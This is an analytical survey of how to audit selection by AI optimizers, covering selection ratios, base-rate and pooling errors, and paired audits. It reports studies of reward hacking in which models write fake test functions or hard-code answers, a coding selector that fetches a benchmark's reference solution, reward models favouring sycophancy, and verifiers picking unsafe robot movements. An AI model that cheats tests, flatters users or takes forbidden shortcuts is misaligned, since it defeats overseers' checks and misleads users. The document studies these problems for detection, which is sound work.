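Let p be the flagged share of one decision's candidate list. A neutral selector picks a flagged candidate with probability p, so the expected number of flagged choices is the sum of p over all decisions. The selection ratio is the actual number of flagged choices divided by this sum. If decisions are independent, the variance of that number under neutral selection is the sum of p(1 − p) over all decisions.

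In a hypothetical log of 1,000 decisions with eight candidates each, 160 of the 8,000 candidates are flagged, and the optimizer chose a flagged candidate 30 times. Neutral selection would give 160 / 8 = 20 flagged choices on average, so the ratio is 30 / 20 = 1.5. The strength of this evidence depends on how the flagged candidates are spread across the decisions.

| Location of the 160 flagged candidates | Mixed sets | Standard deviation | Excess of 10, in standard deviations | Chance of 30 or more if neutral |
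|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in each of 160 lists | 160 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 1.5% |
| Four in each of 40 lists | 40 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.1% |
| All eight places in 20 lists | 0 | 0 | None possible | 0% |

In the last row there are no mixed sets, so the optimizer has to make exactly 20 flagged choices and the auditor learns nothing.

Real logs often contain some lists in which every candidate is flagged, and these pull the ratio toward 1. Suppose 80 of the flagged candidates fill ten whole lists and the other 80 are in separate, mixed lists that also contain unflagged candidates. A neutral selector would still be expected to make 20 flagged choices, but ten of those are forced. If the optimizer makes 30 flagged choices, 20 of them come from the mixed lists, where a neutral selector would have made ten. The ratio is 1.5 overall and 2 among the mixed lists. An audit should report both ratios and the number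 of mixed lists.

That number also determines how much data an audit needs. If each mixed set has eight candidates, one of them flagged, an auditor needs about 240 mixed sets for an 80% chance of detecting a true ratio of 1.5 at the 5% significance level. Collecting that many sets takes about 1,500 decisions at a base rate of 2% and about 30,000 at 0.1%.

These calculations treat decisions as independent, but an agent's decisions within one task usually aren't. Suppose the 160 mixed sets in the table's first row come from 25 tasks, and decisions within a task have a correlation of 0.2. The variance roughly doubles, and the excess falls from 2.4 standard deviations to about 1.7, which is no longer convincing.

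A bootstrap over tasks allows for this dependence. The auditor draws whole tasks at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original, recalculates the ratio, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results gives an interval for the ratio. Bhandari and colleagues used 10,000 resamples. If the turns were independent, the interval for the first row would run from about 1.0 to 2.0, but dependence would make it wider.

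### The pooling error

The flagged share of all candidates pooled together can serve as the base rate if every list has the same length. If the lengths differ, it can be badly wrong.

Suppose 100 decisions have 32 candidates each, 10% of them flagged, and another 900 decisions have four candidates each, 1% of them flagged. The pool contains 6,800 candidates, 356 of them (5.2%) flagged. A neutral selector makes about ten flagged choices from the long lists and nine from the short ones, or 1.9% of all choices. Dividing 1.9% by 5.2% gives a ratio of 0.36, as if the selector were filtering out most of the flagged candidates.

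The long lists supply almost half of the candidates but only a tenth of the choices. Averaging the flagged share over decisions, as the definition of the base rate requires, corrects for this imbalance and gives a base rate of 1.9% and a ratio of 1.

Pooling can also make a neutral selector look biased towards flagged actions. If the long lists are 1% flagged and the short ones 10%, the pooled ratio is about 1.6. The risk is greatest when list length depends on the situation, for example if an agent drafts more commands on difficult turns, which also produce more test edits.

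### Adjusting for other features

The uniform draw ignores everything about a candidate except its flag, so a selector that favours some other property may appear to favour flagged actions. Suppose each of the 160 mixed sets contains four long commands and four short ones, and the test edit is always long. Suppose also that the selector doesn't favour test edits as such, but is twice as likely to pick any given long command as any given short one. It then picks the test edit with probability 2/12, or one in six, instead of one in eight. It would make about 27 flagged choices on average, so the observed 30 would be unremarkable.

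A *conditional logit* can separate the two preferences. This is a statistical model of choices from a list, which the economist Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s and applied to how people travel to work. For a selector that may care about flags and length, it is

probability of choosing a candidate = exp(β × flag + θ × length) / the sum of exp(β × flag + θ × length) over the list

where flag is 1 for a flagged candidate and 0 otherwise. The auditor finds the values of β and θ that fit the logged choices best. The quantity exp(β) is then how many times as likely the selector is to take a flagged candidate as an unflagged one of the same length on the same list.

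Anything that all the candidates in a set share, such as the difficulty of the task, cancels out of the fraction. If every candidate is flagged, β cancels too. Only mixed sets therefore provide information about the flag in the conditional logit, as in the uniform-draw test.

Even without other features, exp(β) can differ a lot from the selection ratio. A ratio of 1.5 corresponds to an exp(β) of about 1.6 in the first row of the table but 3 in the second, because moving from 50% to 75% takes a stronger preference than moving from 12.5% to 18.75%. The ratio is better for describing how many extra flagged actions result, while exp(β) is better for comparing the preferences of selectors that faced different lists.

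Whether to adjust for a feature depends partly on what one thinks the optimizer should value. A selector might favour long commands because its objective wrongly rewards length as if it were progress. If that error leads to more test edits, adjusting for length would remove the effect the auditor is looking for, so it makes sense to report the ratio with and without the adjustment. Features missing from the log cause a different problem, omitted-variable bias, which is well known from studies of lending.

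Near-copies can also distort the estimate. The conditional logit assumes that adding a candidate doesn't change the relative odds among the others, so two identical test edits together have twice the odds of one. A selector that reads the whole list may instead treat them as a single option. An auditor can merge the duplicates and check whether the estimate changes much.

### Which candidates count as available

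As with the feed on X, the base rate depends on whether the auditor counts candidates before or after filtering. It also depends on whether the auditor counts them before or after training. Suppose test edits made up 1% of an agent's drafts before its latest round of training and make up 4% now. A filter discards about half of the test edits, so they make up 2% of the drafts that reach the selector. They make up 3% of the commands that run.

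| Base rate taken from | Base rate | Selection ratio | What the ratio covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts before the latest training | 1% | 3 | Training, filter and selector |
| Raw drafts now | 4% | 0.75 | Filter and selector |
| Filtered drafts now | 2% | 1.5 | Selector alone |

All three ratios are correct. Training raised the share fourfold, the filter halved it, and the selector raised it by half. These effects multiply, so the overall factor is 3.

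Ecologists face the same choice when they calculate selection ratios for habitats. *Resource Selection by Animals*, a standard handbook on these ratios by Bryan Manly and co-authors, distinguishes studies that measure availability once for a whole population from studies that measure it for each animal. A log with one candidate list per decision resembles the second kind of study but is more detailed.

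In *The Comparison of Usage and Availability Measurements for Evaluating Resource Preference* (1980), Douglas Johnson distinguished four levels of selection: the region where a species lives, the home range of an animal within that region, the habitats it uses within its home range, and the food it eats there. A duck might settle where there is plenty of wetland and then use the wetland in proportion to its area. A study within the home range would give a ratio of 1, even though the duck clearly preferred wetland when it settled. An optimizer's training, filter and selector form a similar sequence.

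Johnson also warned that the results depend heavily on what the researcher counts as available. Suppose a study area is 50% lake, 30% forest and 20% grassland, and 45% of deer sightings are in the forest and 55% in the grassland. If the researcher counts the lake as available, the selection ratio for forest is 1.5 and the deer appear to prefer forest. If the researcher leaves out the lake, forest covers 60% of the remaining area, so the ratio falls to 0.75 and the deer appear to avoid forest.

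Malformed commands in an agent's log can cause the same problem as the lake in the deer example. If half of the drafts are malformed and the selector never picks them, leaving them out halves the ratio for every other kind of command. Johnson ranked the habitats by use and by availability and compared the differences in rank, which makes the relative results much less sensitive to whether a doubtful habitat is included. An auditor can do something similar by dividing the ratio for test edits by the ratio for other usable commands. In the deer example, the ratio for forest divided by the ratio for grassland is about 0.55 with or without the lake.

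### The model before training as a baseline

When a model has no selector, its behaviour before training may be the only available base rate. The auditor should run the old model on the same saved situations as the new one, so that a change in the tasks isn't mistaken for a change in the model. The resulting ratio measures the combined effect of every training step and is a poor guide to what further training will do.

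*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied this in 325 training runs, using two small language models and programming problems with a loophole. In one version, the prompt told the model that a function called run_tests() would check its answer, but didn't show the function. The model could therefore write its own run_tests() that passed anything. The paper defined the onset of cheating as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled attempts cheated.

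A model that cheated more often at the start could take much longer to reach onset than one that cheated less. For the same starting model, the order of the problems, the number of attempts per problem and the learning rate all changed the timing, which also differed between runs with identical settings.

One reason is that small advantages compound. As an invented example, suppose one model starts out cheating 1% of the time, and each training step multiplies its odds of cheating by 1.10. Another model starts at 4%, and each step multiplies its odds by 1.05. The first model passes 50% at step 49, and the second at step 66.

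The selection ratio for cheating depends on how often other attempts succeed. In Deng and colleagues' setup, a successful cheat earned the same reward as a correct solution, so the reward favoured cheating only over failed attempts. For comparison, suppose 2% of attempts cheat and a best-of-16 optimizer breaks ties at random. The selection ratio is about 1.9 if half of the attempts are correct, but about 12 if only 2% are. Cheating also took over sooner when training began with easy problems. Deng and colleagues suggest this was because the hard problems then came together near the end, when few correct solutions competed with cheating.

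A fault that is rare at first can still spread during training. In another version of the task, the prompt showed some example tests. Among the early attempts that passed only those examples, ordinary wrong solutions were fairly common and attempts that clearly hard-coded the expected answers were much rarer, but hard-coding came to dominate training. An auditor who flagged only the most frequent early faults would have missed it.

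To predict the onset, Deng and colleagues built a simulator, also called SimHack. For each problem, it tracks the probability that an attempt is correct, a cheat or something else. It repeatedly samples attempts and updates these probabilities, using effects estimated from real training runs. They fitted it to ten reference runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and tested it on a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new training setups. The error in the predicted median onset averaged 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates based on five real runs of each setup. The predicted and actual order of the setups had a correlation of 0.85. But the new setups used problems from the same pool as the reference runs, so a developer with a different set of problems would need new reference runs.

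Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses the related question of why a trait becomes more common during training. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that drive the change. These measurements would be more informative than a single before-and-after ratio, which combines all those pressures.

### Padding the candidate list

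An owner can lower the ratio by adding weak flagged candidates. The agent with eight drafts per turn has a base rate of 2% and a chosen share of 3%, so its ratio is 1.5. Suppose the owner adds a ninth draft to every list, a test edit so crude that the selector will never pick it. The base rate rises to 12.9% and the ratio falls to 0.23, although the agent runs as many test edits as before.

Padding can't lower the chosen share, so an audit should always report the chosen share next to the ratio. The auditor can also rerun the generator on a sample of saved situations and check whether it produces flagged drafts as often as the log shows. A sudden rise in the base rate just before an audit would warrant a closer look.

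Dropping hopeless candidates, such as commands that fail with a syntax error, before calculating the base rate also helps, provided that the test for "hopeless" doesn't depend on the optimizer's score. Keeping only candidates that scored close to the winner would be a mistake. If the objective undervalues honest commands, many of them will fall below that threshold, and removing them raises the flagged share of the remaining candidates. The error that the audit should detect then moves the ratio towards 1.

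### Estimating the base rate from the top k strategies

Labelling every candidate may be impossible if a pricing tool considers thousands of strategies and a person has to judge each one. Beale and colleagues suggest ranking a large sample of strategies by score and inspecting only the top k. If p is the flagged share of those k strategies and Υ is the selection odds ratio, the estimated base rate is

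η = p / [(1 − p) × Υ + p]

This is the definition of the odds ratio, solved for the base rate. For example, if 20 of the top 200 strategies are flagged and Υ is 5, the estimated base rate is 0.1 / (0.9 × 5 + 0.1), or about 2.2%.

The formula can't be applied directly because it requires Υ, which the audit is meant to find. Beale and colleagues propose labelling another small, well-chosen subset to estimate how much higher and more variable the flagged scores are. The theoretical formulas then give a value for Υ.

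A less obvious difficulty is that Υ describes the single winner, while p describes the top k. Beale and colleagues simulated searches over 10,000 strategies, 10% of them flagged, and inspected the top 200 as well as the winner. In the Gaussian case where flagged scores were both higher and more spread out, flagged strategies made up 38.6% of the top 200 but won 86.8% of the searches. The odds ratio for the winner is about 59, and using it in the formula gives a base rate of about 1%, a tenth of the true figure. The odds ratio for the top 200 is about 5.7, which gives the correct 10%. An auditor who uses this estimator therefore needs an odds ratio that matches the chosen k.

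The flagged share of the top k is also a poor estimate of how often the winner is flagged. It was too low in five of the six simulated cases where flagged strategies had an advantage. Beale and colleagues got better estimates by fitting curves to the upper tails of the flagged and unflagged scores and then simulating winners from those curves. Their estimate was 90.3% in the case where the true figure was 86.8%. The method tends to overestimate, though, and its results vary a lot between samples. Inspecting the top 500 instead of the top 200 reduced the variation.

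A top-k sample can easily miss an advantage. In the same simulations, a statistical test on the top 200 detected a difference between flagged and unflagged scores about 90% of the time in the Gaussian case above. When returns were fat-tailed and flagged scores were higher but no more variable, flagged strategies won the searches at twice their base rate, but the test detected a difference only 5.4% of the time, about the rate expected from false alarms alone.

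## Controlled experiments with language models and robots

Researchers have found over-selection in experiments with coding agents, chat models and simulated robot arms, where they controlled the generator, the score or the number of candidates. The selectors usually had clear preferences, but some over-selected a feature that their scores penalize. Others seemed to filter out dangerous actions but allowed about twice as many as an accurate selector did.

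### What selectors for coding agents prefer

Bhandari and colleagues tested their agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks done by typing commands into a terminal. One generator, Qwen3.6-35B, solves about 47% of the tasks alone, and the other, K2-Horizon-375B, solves about 73%. The selectors, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, were stronger models that solve more than 80%. They saw the candidate commands but not the generator's private reasoning. They were instructed to prefer concrete, verifiable actions and to penalize repeating a failed command or finishing too early.

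A program labelled the behaviours in each candidate. Compared with a uniform draw, the selectors over-selected commands that edit a file, run a test, try out the latest edit or install a package. They under-selected commands that only read files, as well as empty or malformed responses. These gaps were significant at the 1% level in every setting. The selectors also tended to under-select candidates that repeated a command without changing anything, but that gap was not significant when K2-Horizon was the generator.

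Most of these preferences follow from the instructions, and they seem to have helped. With eight candidates per turn, the pass rate rose from 47.5% to 55.2% for Qwen3.6 and from 73.3% to 76.7% for K2-Horizon, and attempts took about half as many turns. A good selector would ideally have a ratio above 1 for "runs a test".

It is harder to tell which property the selectors were responding to. The chosen candidates also had longer commands, often several chained together. A candidate that edits a script, runs it and checks the output earns several labels, so an apparent preference for testing may partly be a preference for doing more per turn. With K2-Horizon, the chosen commands also came with more private reasoning, which the selectors never saw. A selector can therefore over-select a property it can't observe if that property tends to occur with an observable one.

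Over-selecting a good behaviour can also cause failures. In one task, the agent had to merge user data from three sources and report conflicts under the names source_a, source_b and source_c. Without a selector, Qwen3.6 passed in all four runs. In a run where Kimi-K3 chose among eight drafts, five drafts used the required names but wrote the script without running it. Kimi-K3 picked a draft that used the names a, b and c, because that draft ran the script immediately. The script crashed, and the agent repaired it and checked the report against its own wrong names. Kimi-K3 then chose to submit, and the attempt failed.

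The label "runs a test" also applies regardless of the test's quality. On 36 of the harder tasks, a language model judged whole attempts for bad habits, including reliance on tests that would pass even if the code were wrong. This habit appeared in 58% of Qwen3.6's attempts without a selector, and selection reduced that by 14 to 17 percentage points. It appeared in 18% of K2-Horizon's attempts, and selection did not reduce it.

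### Whether selection increases cheating

To check whether selection encourages shortcuts, Bhandari and colleagues had a language model examine all 2,300 passing attempts for cheating. It looked for edits to the tests, tampering with the grading, and answers copied from the reference solution or from outside the task. It flagged 4 of the 430 passing attempts made without a selector (0.93%) and 13 of the 1,870 made with one (0.70%).

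The second rate divided by the first is 0.75, which might suggest that selection reduces cheating slightly. But the counts are tiny. The usual approximation for the uncertainty of such a ratio works on its logarithm:

standard error = √(1/4 − 1/430 + 1/13 − 1/1,870) ≈ 0.57

The 95% interval is then 0.75 × exp(±1.96 × 0.57), or roughly 0.2 to 2.3. Selection may have cut the rate of cheating by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 1/4 term, which represents the four cases without a selector, so running more attempts with a selector would barely narrow the interval.

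The true uncertainty is greater, because the formula treats the cases as independent and they cluster in a few tasks. In three cases, the agent downloaded a published fix for the same compiler bug, and two of those were among the four without a selector. In three others, it restored a repaired file from one project's version history.

The 0.75 compares finished attempts from two sets of runs, so it is also not a selection ratio. Attempts with a selector were about half as long and reached different situations, so they offered fewer and different opportunities to cheat. A selector could favour shortcuts whenever they appeared and still produce less cheating overall because fewer shortcuts appeared.

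Judging only passing attempts misses any shortcut that did not pass the grader. It also means that a selector that produces more honest passes lowers the cheating share even if the number of cheats stays the same. Dividing by all attempts instead gives 4 in 712 without a selector and 13 in 2,848 with one, a ratio of 0.81. The judge was also a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the two selectors, so it might miss the same shortcuts as that selector.

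In one case the selector clearly chose a shortcut. At turn 21 of the mteb-retrieve task, it picked a command that tried to reach the benchmark's public code repository, reasoning that the task's source code probably defined the expected answer. Over the following turns, it picked commands that downloaded the repository and read the reference solution. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that a selector judging only progress can favour such shortcuts when a task is ambiguous.

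This case shows that the problem can occur, but not how often. To measure its frequency, an auditor would need to flag every candidate command that would access a published solution, including the rejected ones, and apply the uniform-draw test. This would test the selector far more directly than comparing finished attempts.

Small samples can also make a selector look worse than it is. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) examines agents that try to improve by adopting new skills. Changes that made the agent worse were 30.5% of the candidates but 62.1% of those accepted, a selection ratio of 2.0. The interval was so wide that random acceptance could explain the result. In head-to-head comparisons, selectors that relied on trial runs chose the better candidate 49.7% of the time, about chance level. These selectors usually had only one trial run per candidate, so luck may have mattered more than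 any preference for bad changes.

### Agreement with false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favour sycophantic answers, which agree with a user's false belief. They added user pressure to factual questions, either a suggested answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or a challenge to the model's first reply ("Are you sure?"). For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers.

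Agreeing answers had a higher average score than corrections on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and a lower one on the rest. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged a first reply.

The researchers then sorted the prompts by the direction of this gap and ran best-of-N with a different generator, which answered without the special instructions. As N grew, the selected answer agreed with the user more often on prompts where the scores favoured agreement and less often on prompts where they favoured correction.

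The average gap predicted the right direction, which is partly unsurprising because the same reward model measured the gap and then made the selection. But the prediction could have failed, because the new generator might have written quite different answers. The covariance identity for best-of-N also depends on the highest-scoring answers, which can favour a different category than the average score does.

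The gap has to come from answers to the same prompt, since the optimizer compares those. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives the example of four candidates with true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives all four the same top score, the choice is effectively random and the expected quality is about 0.74. The judge may still distinguish easy prompts from hard ones well, but that doesn't help it choose among these four.

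The sycophancy result means that a single ratio over all prompts can hide opposite preferences. Suppose agreement has a selection ratio of 1.6 on 35% of prompts and 0.7 on the other 65%, with the same base rate throughout. The overall ratio is 1.0, so the optimizer looks neutral even though it makes users' misconceptions worse on about a third of the prompts. Splitting the prompts would reveal this, but the split should be based on separate data, as it was in this experiment. If an auditor sorts prompts by the same choices used to calculate the ratio, chance alone will produce one group above 1 and another below it.

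The 30–40% figure is a share of prompts and doesn't measure the size of the gap. The researchers' instructions produced the even split between agreeing and correcting answers, so the split isn't a base rate for any real generator. Shapira and colleagues note that style may also explain part of the gap, because a model told to support the user may write more warmly and hedge less, but they did not control for length or sentiment. The flag is sometimes doubtful too. In one example prompt, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, and agreeing with that isn't really the same fault as confirming a false medical claim.

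They also found that the generator agreed with users more often after reinforcement learning than before. This fits the theory, but the trained version was an existing public model, so its training reward may have differed from the reward models in the experiment.

An earlier study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. Best-of-N with this reward model increased sycophancy in feedback on users' work but reduced other forms. It still sometimes chose a sycophantic answer over a truthful one, and did so more often than with a reward model designed to be less sycophantic. An optimizer can therefore reduce a bad behaviour even if it has a fault that favours that behaviour.

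### Robot arms that choose unsafe movements

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, found the same problem with physical safety. They tested a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, on 60 simulated tasks, ten times each. The tasks had safety rules about how to grasp objects and avoid obstacles and human hands. At each planning step, the model proposed N short movements, a verifier simulated each one a fraction of a task ahead, and the arm carried out the highest-scoring one. The score weighted predicted safety and predicted progress equally.

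Because the verifier was a physics simulator, the researchers could control its errors. A perfect verifier used the same physics as the test environment. Each imperfect verifier had one of three faults: random errors of about 10 centimetres in predicted object positions, a simulated arm that responded too weakly to commands, or one that responded too strongly.

| Selection | Runs with a safety violation | Relative to no selection | Tasks completed safely |
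|---|---|---|---|
| None (N = 1) | 10.3% | 1 | 43.8% |
| Perfect verifier, N = 75 | 4.5% | 0.44 | 49.8% |
| Position errors, N = 75 | 9.8% | 0.95 | 44.5% |
| Arm too weak, N = 75 | 7.8% | 0.76 | 48.7% |
| Arm too strong, N = 75 | 9.5% | 0.92 | 47.8% |
| All three imperfect verifiers together | 9.1% | 0.88 | 47.0% |

With the same robot model, number of candidates and scoring rule, the imperfect verifiers allowed about twice as many violations as the perfect one. Their errors prevented most of the safety improvement that selection could have brought. An auditor who compared each verifier only with no selection would miss this loss, because every relative rate is below 1.

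A ratio below 1 therefore shows only that the optimizer does better than a random pick, which is a low standard for a system built to choose well. A stricter test compares its choices with the choices that a more accurate score would produce from the same candidates. Real systems have no perfect verifier, but an auditor could have people, or a slower and more detailed simulation, score a sample of the candidate lists.

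The fall from 10.3% to 9.1% is small enough to be chance. If the runs were independent, it would be less than one standard error, while the gap between 9.1% and 4.5% would be about four standard errors. Neither comparison gives a strict selection ratio, because each counts whole runs, and every movement changes the options the arm has next.

### Accepted and missed unsafe choices

Khattar and colleagues divide the unsafe movements that a verifier selects into two types, based on whether the verifier predicted the violation. In an *accepted unsafe choice*, the verifier predicts the violation but selects the movement anyway because the predicted progress outweighs the penalty. In a *missed unsafe choice*, the verifier wrongly predicts no violation.

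Suppose one movement has a safety score of −0.2 and a progress score of 0.5, while another has a safety score of 0 and a progress score of 0.2. With equal weights of one half, the totals are 0.15 and 0.10, so the verifier selects the first movement, which is unsafe. This is an accepted choice, and even a perfect verifier can make it. If position errors cause the verifier to score the first movement's safety as 0, its total rises to 0.25 and the choice becomes a missed one.

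A larger weight on safety, or a rule that rejects every movement with a predicted violation, can prevent accepted choices. Missed choices require better predictions, because the verifier has no predicted violation to penalize or reject.

To isolate missed choices, the researchers applied a safety-first rule to saved decisions from 40 of the tasks. The rule discards every movement with a predicted violation, then picks the remaining movement with the most predicted progress. Any unsafe movement it picks is therefore one whose violation was not predicted. With position errors, the rule picked an unsafe movement in 95 decisions at N = 5 and 161 at N = 75. A longer list is more likely to contain a movement that makes fast progress through a forbidden contact and looks safe only because of a prediction error.

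Part of the increase may have a different cause. At N = 5, the rule found no apparently safe movement in 268 decisions, and the researchers left these out of the count. At N = 75, there was always one. Those 268 situations were probably more dangerous than average. If a quarter of them led to missed unsafe choices at N = 75, that would account for the whole increase of 66.

The results for the other two faults don't have this weakness. For these, the researchers counted missed choices in complete runs at each N, using the ordinary weighted score, and the number of decisions varied by less than 1%. Missed choices rose from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm was too weak and from 16 to 42 when it was too strong. The runs reached different situations at different N, but the trend was in the same direction for all three faults.

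An audit could easily miss this. If the auditor flagged movements using the verifier's predictions, the safety-first rule would have a selection ratio of zero at every N, even as the number of truly unsafe movements grew. The flag has to come from a source that doesn't share the optimizer's errors. In the experiment with position errors, the researchers replayed every candidate with accurate physics, so their records could be used to calculate a proper selection ratio. They report the number of unsafe choices but not the share of candidates that were unsafe.

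In some groups of tasks, violations rose again as the search grew. On the hardest tasks involving human hands, with a simulated arm that was too strong, the violation rate rose from 10% at N = 30 to 18% at N = 75, but that is only five and nine runs out of 50. With 18 repetitions per task instead of ten, the rates were 13% and 20%. Khattar and colleagues say they picked these groups after seeing the results, so the averages over all 60 tasks are better evidence.

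Soft best-of-N, which sometimes picks a movement below the top score, helped a little. Violations fell from 7.8% to 5.2% for the arm that was too weak and from 9.5% to 7.2% for the one that was too strong. But the best setting differed between faults, so an owner who doesn't know which fault the verifier has can't easily choose a setting.

Reweighting the score was less reliable. The researchers searched for the weights that gave the best true reward, and with position errors the best weight on safety was zero. Safe completions rose from 273 to 286 of 600 runs, but runs with violations also rose, from 51 to 55. When the safety predictions are this poor, ignoring them can improve the overall score.

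### A keyword that comes with better answers

Over-selection can also arise when the score does not favour the flagged category. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a language model to write good answers that mention "AI" repeatedly and bad answers that don't. The bad answers were sometimes harmful because their training examples told users to do dangerous things without warning them of the risks. This pattern appeared mainly when the prompt contained the phrase "can you".

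GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness. Answers containing the keyword "AI" usually ranked higher because they were better in this experiment, even though GPT-4.1 preferred the answer without "AI" 79.4% of the time when two answers had similar content. A reward model trained on these rankings also learned to favour the keyword. Best-of-N with this reward model raised the share of keyword answers from 20% at N = 1 to 60% at N = 16, a selection ratio of 3.

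That reward model had its own bias, so the researchers repeated the test with four public reward models trained on other data. They first gave each model 1,000 pairs of answers that were as similar as possible except for the keyword. Then they looked at the scores of the candidates the generator had written.

| Reward model | Keyword version preferred in matched pairs | Keyword advantage in matched pairs | Keyword advantage among actual candidates |
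|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the rankings above | 76.9% | +0.61 | +8.48 |
| Skywork-Reward | 24.2% | −4.52 | +31.1 |
| SARM | 13.8% | −0.03 | +0.09 |
| URM | 12.9% | −1.57 | +6.54 |
| QRM | 30.3% | −0.36 | +1.02 |

The advantages are differences in average score, and each reward model has its own scale, so only the signs of the advantages can be compared between rows. All four public models penalize the keyword when everything else is nearly equal. However, they give keyword answers much higher scores among the actual candidates, because those answers are better in other ways. Skywork-Reward scores them about two standard deviations higher. The share of keyword answers rose with N for all four models.

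This result depends on the generator. When the researchers used SARM to select answers from two ordinary models, in which the keyword had no link to quality, keyword use fell between N = 4 and N = 16, from 15.6% to 13.4% for one model and from 17.6% to 14.8% for the other. These falls may be chance, but with the specially trained generator, the same reward model increased keyword use.

An auditor who saw only the selection ratio would probably blame the score. Penalizing the keyword would lower the ratio, but it would also lead the selector to choose worse answers, since this generator rarely writes a good answer without the keyword. Retraining the generator so that its good answers no longer depend on the keyword would be a better fix.

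Hahm and colleagues also varied how closely the keyword was tied to quality, training a new reward model each time.

| Link between keyword and quality | Keyword share at N = 1 | Keyword share at N = 16 | Selection ratio | Selection odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, mainly after "can you" | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Strong, on all prompts | 45.4% | 97.2% | 2.1 | 42 |
| Weak | 11.0% | 33.2% | 3.0 | 4.0 |

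When the link was negligible, the keyword share did not rise. Even a small quality advantage was therefore enough to triple it.

The selection ratio is a poor guide to the strength of the effect here, and the odds ratio is much better. The selection ratio is lowest for the generator with a strong link on all prompts, where it cannot exceed 2.2, yet that selector chose keyword answers at almost every opportunity. With two candidates, it chose a keyword answer 65% of the time, and about 70% of lists would contain one if the candidates were independent and the rate were the same on every prompt.

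The effect extended beyond the word "AI". The researchers trained generators whose better answers promoted Tesla, Coca-Cola or Nike, contained sexist, populist or militarist propaganda, or expressed goals such as self-preservation. Best-of-N amplified all nine biases. But the researchers had deliberately tied each bias to quality, and they say whether such links arise in ordinary training remains an open question.

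### Where the experiments agree and differ

In all these experiments, what the selector over-selected depended on the candidates it chose from as well as on its score. SARM selected more keyword answers from one generator but not from others. The same reward models favoured agreement on some prompts and correction on others. A selection ratio therefore applies to a particular combination of generator, selector and situations, and an auditor can't assume it will stay the same when one of them changes.

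The experiments differ on the effect of increasing the number of candidates, N. Missed unsafe choices and keyword answers became more common as N grew, while agreement with users rose or fell depending on the prompt. Judged cheating by coding agents did not increase, with nine cases at N = 4 and four at N = 8, but these results are weak evidence of what would happen with hundreds of candidates. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, best-of-N accuracy on school mathematics problems peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512, as the reward model's errors came to dominate the choice.

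The experiments also differ in how directly they measure selection. For ordinary behaviours, Bhandari and colleagues compared each pick with the list of candidates it was chosen from. For keyword answers, the rate at N = 1 works equally well as a base rate, because each prompt gets a single answer and the choice doesn't affect anything that follows. It works less well for robots and coding agents, because their earlier choices change their later options.

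The clearest faults were ones the researchers had planted. Hahm and colleagues created the link between keyword and quality, and Khattar and colleagues added the verifier's errors. The sycophancy experiment used existing reward models, but the researchers wrote the instructions that produced the agreeing answers. Only the coding-agent experiment used ordinary models for both generating and selecting. It found strong preferences for useful behaviour, one clear case of a selector pursuing a shortcut, and too few cases of cheating to tell whether selection makes it more common.

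## Paired audits: changing one attribute and watching the decision

A selection ratio can show that an optimizer favours flagged candidates, but not whether the flag is the reason, because flagged candidates usually differ from the rest in other ways. Economists who study discrimination have the same problem, since lenders and employers know things about applicants that researchers can't see. A *paired audit* avoids it by submitting two cases that differ in only one attribute and comparing the decisions.

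### Testers who apply in person

In early paired audits, researchers recruited pairs of testers, for example one Black and one white, matched them on things like age, height and dress, gave them equivalent histories and trained them to behave alike. Both testers visited the same estate agent, lender or employer. Yinger's 1986 experiment with estate agents began a long series of such tests in housing. In mortgage lending, Ross et al. (2008) found that lenders in Chicago gave minority testers less information about loans and less coaching than white testers, and followed up with them less often.

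*Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) describes several weaknesses of in-person tests in the job market. Matching can't remove every difference between two people. The testers also know what the study is for, so they may unintentionally act differently in interviews. Testers are expensive, so most studies use only a few pairs, and one badly matched pair can strongly affect the result. These problems may not always matter in practice. Ross and co-authors checked whether their results depended on which testers they sent and found no significant evidence that they did.

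### Applicants who exist only on paper

A correspondence study replaces the testers with written applications from fictional people. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 résumés to more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago. Most ads received four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. Within each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh, and the other a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names.

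Bertrand and Mullainathan express the size of this gap in years of work experience. An extra year raised the callback rate by about 0.4 percentage points, so a white name had about the same effect as eight more years. But for white names alone, an extra year added about 0.7 points, which makes the gap equivalent to less than five years.

For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. They usually sent eight per job, in pairs with one white and one Black name. Within 30 days, employers had contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names.

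The researchers tested each company many times, so they could compare companies. The racial gap in contact rates had a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points across companies, almost as large as the average gap. The fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black names, of which about one at most should be a false positive. Men and women had nearly equal contact rates on average, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

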